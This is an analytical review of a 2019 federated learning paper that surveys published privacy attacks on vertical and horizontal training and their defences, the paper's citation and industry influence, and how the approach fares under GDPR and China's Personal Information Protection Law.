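SecureBoost, which Yang, Liu and Chen helped design, is the vertical version of a popular method that combines many decision trees, and it needs no coordinator. Each tree sorts customers with questions such as whether their income is above 30,000. To choose a question, B sends A an encrypted gradient for every customer. A groups the customers into bins by a feature's value, adds up the encrypted gradients in each bin and returns the totals. B decrypts them and picks the best place to split the customers.

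The totals can reveal which customers are in each bin if B tags their gradients with recognisable digits. If four customers' gradients end in the digits 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000, a total ending in 0101 must include the first and third customers. Weng and colleagues hid these tags in digits too small to affect training. In their most reliable setting, B correctly placed all 1,860 tagged customers for each of A's ten features. Tagging more customers made the placements less reliable.

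Bins give only a rough idea of someone's data, but that can be enough to train a model. Weng and colleagues trained one on the leaked bins, using a few complete records to estimate the bins' limits. It matched the original model's accuracy of 81.23%, whether they used 10 complete records or 320. They don't report results for a model trained without A's data, so it's unclear how much the leaked bins contributed.

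### Predictions also leak

Even if training were perfectly secure, the model's predictions could still reveal A's data. In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) assumed that B sees only the finished model and its confidence scores. If a logistic regression model gives a customer an 88% chance of repaying a loan, the customer's combined score is about 2. If B's own features contribute 0.5, A's must contribute 1.5. If A has only one feature, with a parameter of 0.5, B can work out that its value is 3.

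A model with $c$ classes gives $c-1$ such equations, so B can recover up to $c-1$ unknown features exactly. On a dataset with 11 classes and 48 features, Luo and colleagues recovered ten features without error. For more features or more complicated models, they trained a neural network on many predictions to estimate the missing values. Its estimates were much better than random guesses even when A held 60% of the features.

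This assumes that B knows more than the 2019 protocol reveals to it, which is only B's own parameters. Luo and colleagues argue that the label holder needs the whole model to check and explain its decisions, which seems likely for a bank that has to justify refusing a loan. In *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022) also tested an attacker without access to the model's internals. They report that their attack worked with and without this access, and that its error was at best a half or a third of the error in Luo's attack.

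The paper's security definition allows leakage through the output, because it covers only what the output doesn't reveal. But Yang and colleagues also write that the prediction steps "do not lead to information leakage", which is wrong if a company receives the scores and knows the model. Encryption can't prevent this leakage, because the company has to read the result.

### What defences cost

Hu and colleagues had each company add random noise to its contributions before encrypting them. On the handwritten digits, guesses of the labels became no better than chance, while the model's accuracy stayed above 90% even at one of the stronger noise settings. Telling zeros from ones is easy, so the noise could reduce accuracy more on other tasks. It also makes the model no longer lossless.

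They took the idea of adding noise from differential privacy but don't claim its formal guarantee. Differential privacy usually hides whether a person is in the data, which both companies already know after matching their customers. Still, the method is a counterexample to the 2019 paper's objection that differential privacy requires sending the data elsewhere, because the noise protects numbers the companies would exchange anyway.

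Noise is less useful against some of the other attacks. Weng and colleagues note that a colluding B would still get a noisy copy of A's data, and a model trained on that copy might be equally good. Luo and colleagues consider differential privacy unsuitable for individual predictions, because the model would have to give nearly the same answer for everyone. They found that rounding the scores to one decimal place stopped the attack that solved equations exactly but barely affected the attack that used a neural network. Jiang and colleagues are more positive about compressing or randomising the scores.

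The two companies could also split each gradient into random-looking pieces, as the three firms did with their losses, so that neither company sees its own gradient. This removes the equations that the training attacks depend on, but slows training. Larger batches and smaller learning rates also make Weng's attack harder, but they require more communication and longer training.

Attacks on labels have also improved. *LEA* (2026) describes one that tries out possible labellings, trains a simulated model for each and compares the results. It needs no outside data, and under that condition it was 50% to 90% more accurate than the best earlier attacks. It also withstood two common defences, gradient noise and compression. It might not withstand noise as heavy as Hu's, but a company shouldn't assume that a little noise will protect its labels.

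### Horizontal learning

Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that horizontal learning is generally less exposed to privacy threats than vertical learning. Horizontal participants usually exchange updates that combine many people's data, whereas vertical partners exchange numbers about individual customers whom both can identify.

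An update based on one person's data can still reveal all the data it was computed from. In linear regression with a constant term, the gradient for that term is the residual, and the gradient for each feature is the residual times the feature. A gradient of (−2, −4, −6), with the constant term first, means the residual is −2 and the features are 2 and 3. For neural networks, an attacker can start with a random guess at the data and adjust it until it produces the same gradient. Researchers first reconstructed training images this way in 2019, using small networks.

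Yang and colleagues had already warned that exposed gradients can leak data such as image pixels. The reconstruction attacks mostly threaten systems that, unlike theirs, let the server see each participant's gradient. But hiding the gradients gives little protection when there are only two participants, because each can subtract its own gradient from the total to get the other's. Li and colleagues tried this with linear regression and found it much harder to exploit than the vertical case. The attacker had to know 40% to 45% of the values in advance when the other participant had as many records as features, and at least half when there were more records than features.

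Reconstructing images from modern networks also looks difficult. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger attack than earlier ones, in which a curious server knew the correct labels, on current image classifiers and object detectors. They conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern, performance-optimised models, even when a participant's update is computed from a single image. One of the three detectors became vulnerable, but only when participants trained it in a mode meant for making predictions.

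Five of the seven researchers worked at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software. They exclude two stronger kinds of attacker, a server that tampers with the model and an attacker who already has a good idea of what the images look like. They also leave open whether the result applies to other kinds of data, which matters for hospitals and banks because they mostly hold tables. A Swedish pilot project on heart failure readmissions used such data. The privacy regulator concluded that model weights might expose patients' information, and the project was not extended. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) is less reassuring and lists attacks on large batches, repeated rounds and language models. Both papers can be right, since an attack that works in a laboratory may not work on a typical deployed system.

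The assumption that participants are honest is harder to defend. The 2019 paper cites attacks in which a malicious participant trains a generator to imitate other people's data, or plants hidden behaviour in the shared model. Hiding gradients from the server doesn't prevent either attack. However, Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation in which several attacks that corrupt the model had much less effect under realistic conditions.

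In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system that moves computation from users' devices to the server, to make training faster and more accurate and to include more devices. The system relies on protected areas of the server's processors, the same kind of hardware that Yang and colleagues proposed for C, and outsiders can verify its privacy guarantees. Presumably the devices now upload encrypted data, in which case privacy depends more on the hardware and the outside checks than on keeping data on the devices.

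## How influential was the paper, and does its approach satisfy privacy law?

Researchers have cited the paper often despite the gaps in its security argument. Crossref, a registry that gives scholarly works permanent identifiers, counted 4,985 works citing it on 15 April 2026, or nearly two a day since it appeared. Crossref counts only references that publishers send it and that it can match to an identifier. Google Scholar usually finds more because it also searches preprints, theses and reports.

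Many researchers cite the paper for its vocabulary. In *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks*, Soudan, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compare four software packages and introduce federated learning with the same division into horizontal, vertical and transfer learning. They cite the paper for the first two types and illustrate the third with companies in China and the United States, much as the paper does. All four packages can train on horizontally split data, but only Flower and FedML can handle a vertical split. The comparison of features doesn't include transfer learning.

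Soudan and colleagues also cite the paper for the claim that federated learning dates from 2017. The paper credits Google's work of 2016, so a citation does not prove close reading. A citation also does not show that anyone used the method or checked its claims, and an article that breaks the protocol adds as much to the citation count as one that adopts it.

The citation count also misses some of the influence. In a joint paper, Spain's data protection authority and the privacy supervisor for EU institutions (AEPD and EDPS, 2025) divide federated learning into horizontal and vertical types. They refer readers to a blog post for this division and leave out transfer learning.

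### Software, a book and a standard

WeBank released its federated learning software, FATE, as open source in early 2019 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Groups led by Li and Weng attacked it, so outsiders could evidently install and test it, but this doesn't show how many companies train real models with it. Soudan and colleagues chose four packages they describe as among the most frequently cited, and FATE is not one of them.

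Later in 2019, Yang, Liu and Chen expanded the article into a book, *Federated Learning*, with three other authors. The Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cite it, but only for the point that machine learning originally kept data in one place. In 2022, Liu, Yang and other colleagues wrote a long survey, "Vertical Federated Learning: Concepts, Advances and Challenges".

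Yang and his co-authors also promised standards in the article. Yang chaired the working group that produced IEEE 3652.1-2020, a guide to the architecture and uses of federated learning published by the engineers' association IEEE. Like other IEEE guides, it only offers suggestions. It adopts the horizontal, vertical and transfer categories, but because Yang led the group, this is weak evidence that others reached the same division independently.

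### Use by hospitals, drug companies and banks

The best measured results come from horizontal training in medicine. In 2022, Sarthak Pati and colleagues reported on a model that outlines brain tumours in scans. It was trained at 71 sites on six continents with data from 6,314 patients. It was 33% better than a model trained on public scans at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target, and 23% better at outlining the tumour's full extent. The public model had far fewer scans to learn from, so these gains mostly reflect the value of more data. Yang and colleagues predicted this benefit for hospitals, although the project draws at least as much on Google's scheme as on theirs.

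MELLODDY, an EU-backed project in which ten competing drug companies trained models together from 2019 to 2022, is probably the closest thing to the paper's data alliance. Their data covered more than 21 million molecules and 40,000 kinds of laboratory test. The companies shared part of a neural network, and each kept private final layers for predicting the results of its own tests. All ten reported better models than they had alone, with diminishing returns as they added data. The companies had different molecules and labels but the same features, a combination that none of the paper's three formulas covers.

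MELLODDY shows that competitors will train models together, which was far from obvious in 2019. But it had public funding and a fixed end date, and the companies didn't follow the paper's proposal to divide profits according to contribution. Their data described molecules rather than people, so the project hardly tested privacy law.

The payment network Swift reported in 2025 that a model trained through federated learning with 13 banks caught twice as much known fraud as a model trained on one institution's data. The test used ten million artificial transactions, and Swift has an interest in the result. The paper's most distinctive proposal was vertical training between companies such as a bank and a shop, but independent measurements of it are much harder to find. Most public claims about its use in lending and advertising come from companies that sell the technology.

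### Help with compliance, but no exemption

The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agree with Yang and colleagues that federated learning can help companies comply with privacy law. Sending gradients or weights instead of records fits the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what a purpose requires. Each organisation keeps control of its records, so a partner has less opportunity to reuse them for other purposes, and a breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's data at once. The two agencies also expect companies that handle sensitive data, such as medical records, to find it easier to show that their processing is proportionate. In its announcement, *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025), the AEPD calls the technology "strategic".

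The joint paper is less convincing when it argues that federated learning simplifies consent because the data stays on people's devices. That may be true of phones, but a bank's customers gain no control over its database when the bank trains a model there.

The AEPD and EDPS also warn that federated learning doesn't exempt anyone from data protection law. Training on a company's own server still counts as processing personal data, and needs a valid legal basis, transparency, minimisation and security like any other use. Their paper describes a technology and isn't an official EDPS position, but this point follows directly from the GDPR, which defines processing as practically any operation on personal data, not just moving it.

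### What a bank and a shop would have to do

Suppose a bank and an online shop want to train a credit model with the paper's vertical protocol. In Opinion 28/2024, EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's privacy regulators, advises that the parties work out their roles before any processing starts. Companies that decide together why and how to use personal data are joint controllers under Article 26 of the GDPR, and a customer can exercise their rights against either one. A company can be a joint controller without having access to the data, according to a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice cited in EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The shop could therefore be answerable for how the bank uses records that the shop never sees, even though each company keeps its own data.

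They also need a stated purpose. The shop collected its customers' purchase data to deliver goods and take payment, and deciding who gets a loan is a different purpose. Unless the customers consent or a law permits the new use, Article 6(4) requires the shop to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and what safeguards it has. Encryption counts as a safeguard but doesn't address the other four factors. Someone who is refused a mortgage because of what they bought online might reasonably object.

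The companies also need a legal basis for each operation, including entity alignment. In the 2019 version, both companies learn which customers they share, so the shop finds out which of its customers have accounts at the bank, and the bank finds out which of its customers use the shop. The companies therefore exchange readable personal data before training begins. If one partner were a fertility clinic, the match alone could reveal something about a person's health, which Article 9 protects more strictly. The alignment method of Hardy and colleagues is better suited to the law because it hides the matches from both companies.

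Companies will often rely on their legitimate interests as the legal basis. This requires that the processing be necessary for those interests and that people's rights not outweigh them. If two companies can get nearly the same model with federated learning as they would by pooling their records, pooling is hard to defend as necessary. This doesn't prove that the federated version is lawful, though, since the companies still have to show that they need the joint model.

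Credit models bring further duties. The EDPB notes that AI models may be subject to Article 22, which covers automated decisions, and to the duty to assess the impact of high-risk processing before it begins. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it. The same presumably applies to a score computed from two companies' encrypted contributions.

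### When the exchanged numbers are anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so whether it covers a federated system depends largely on whether the numbers that leave each company are anonymous. The AEPD and EDPS warn against assuming that these numbers, or the finished model, are anonymous. They write that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated and works for only a fraction of the data, but they still want a technical and legal analysis of each system at its inception. The owners of a federated system must examine the local models they exchange as well as the final one.

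The EDPB's opinion sets a demanding test for finished models. The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model, either by extracting it or through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training set. Regulators should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should also examine how the company tested the model, for example against reconstruction and against membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one.

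A regression with 20 parameters fitted to 60,000 customers has little capacity to store anyone's record, so it might well pass. Passing could be harder for a large neural network. The opinion names differential privacy, which Yang and colleagues mostly set aside, as an example of a technique regulators should look for.

Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this in September 2025, in a case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. The agency had asked a failed bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. According to the court's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), coded data need not be personal data for a recipient that has no effective way to identify anyone.

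The same judgment limits what a company gains from this. An organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether it can identify them when it collects the data. The agency should therefore have told people about Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify them. The case fell under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but by the same reasoning a bank may have to name its federated partners in its privacy notice even if they receive only numbers they can't read.

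The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 apply this approach in more detail, and they pose a difficulty for the vertical protocol. Company B can't read A's encrypted numbers without C's private key, but the guidelines treat decryption controlled by another party as a way to identify someone if that decryption is reasonably likely to be used. A contract that forbids C to hand over the key doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. So the companies would need evidence for the assumption that C never colludes.

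Whether C handles personal data depends on whose instructions it follows. In one of the EDPB's examples, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency too, because it works on behalf of a retailer that can identify the customers. In another example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute, and the answer depends on whether the institute itself could identify the patients. So if C is a contractor, it may be handling personal data even when it sees only masked gradients, while an independent public body in the same role might not be.

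Gradients are sums over many customers, which makes them safer but not automatically anonymous. The EDPB points out that many techniques can reveal individuals in aggregate data, and that such data may then relate to those individuals. For example, company A could solve for the residuals of both customers in the batch of two. A sum over 60,000 customers is much more likely to be anonymous, at least if the companies don't release many related sums. The batch size can therefore affect whether the GDPR applies. The EDPB's draft guidelines may still change, since the public consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

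### Deleting someone from a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to be forgotten in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. Yang and colleagues don't explain how a federated system would honour this right. The shop can easily delete a row from its table, but that doesn't undo the row's influence, through the residuals, on the bank's parameters.

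If a person asks for their data to be deleted, the companies can probably keep the trained model if it is anonymous. Otherwise, they may have to retrain it without that person's data or find a reliable way to remove the data's influence. Privacy protections during training can make the request harder to answer. Under the alignment method of Hardy and colleagues, for example, the shop doesn't know whether the person was among the shared customers, so it can't tell whether retraining is needed.

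Retraining can also reveal the person who left. Take a very simple model that predicts every customer's loss as the average of three past losses, 5, 4 and 3. It predicts 4. After the first customer's data is gone, it predicts 3.5, and anyone who knows both predictions and the number of customers can recover the deleted value:

$$3 \times 4 - 2 \times 3.5 = 5.$$

This is harder with real models, which involve many more customers and parameters, but a partner in a federation does see the model before and after.

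### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. This would have strengthened the argument that privacy law doesn't apply to encrypted values held by a partner without the key.

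The member states rejected that change. Their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They also want clearer legal grounds for AI training and new safeguards under which developers could train on sensitive data. Those provisions might help both federated and centralised projects, which would weaken the legal incentive to federate. The European Parliament had not agreed its own position at that point. On 19 November, campaigners were still urging legislators to protect citizens' rights in the package, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

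### China's stricter definition

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021, almost three years after the article. It exempts anonymised information, but Article 73 defines anonymisation as processing after which no one can identify a specific person or restore the data. If identification is still possible with additional information, the data is only de-identified, and the law still applies. A decryption key looks very much like additional information, so on a plain reading the encrypted values in the vertical protocol remain personal information as long as C has the key. Unlike the GDPR, the definition isn't limited to means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, which leaves less room for arguing that the risk is negligible.

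The consequences could be more serious in China than in Europe. The Chinese law has no general legitimate-interests basis, so a company needs consent unless it can rely on a contract, a legal duty or another listed ground. Under Article 23, a company that provides personal information to another independent company must also name the recipient, explain the purpose and get the person's separate consent. The law doesn't specify whether sending encrypted intermediate results counts as providing personal information. If it does, the bank and the shop would need much the same consent as if they had exchanged the records themselves, and the legal advantage that Yang and colleagues hoped for would largely disappear.

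Chinese law is a little more accommodating on deletion. Article 47 lets a company keep information that is technically hard to delete if it stops all processing except storage and security measures. It is unclear whether the company could still make predictions with a model trained partly on the person's data.

Chinese policy favors the technique more than the wording of the law does. In December 2022, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the government issued a document encouraging public bodies to offer data in a form that is usable but not visible, while the original records stay where they are. Federated learning fits that description well. But the document doesn't amend the 2021 law, so a company that follows it still needs a legal basis for the training.
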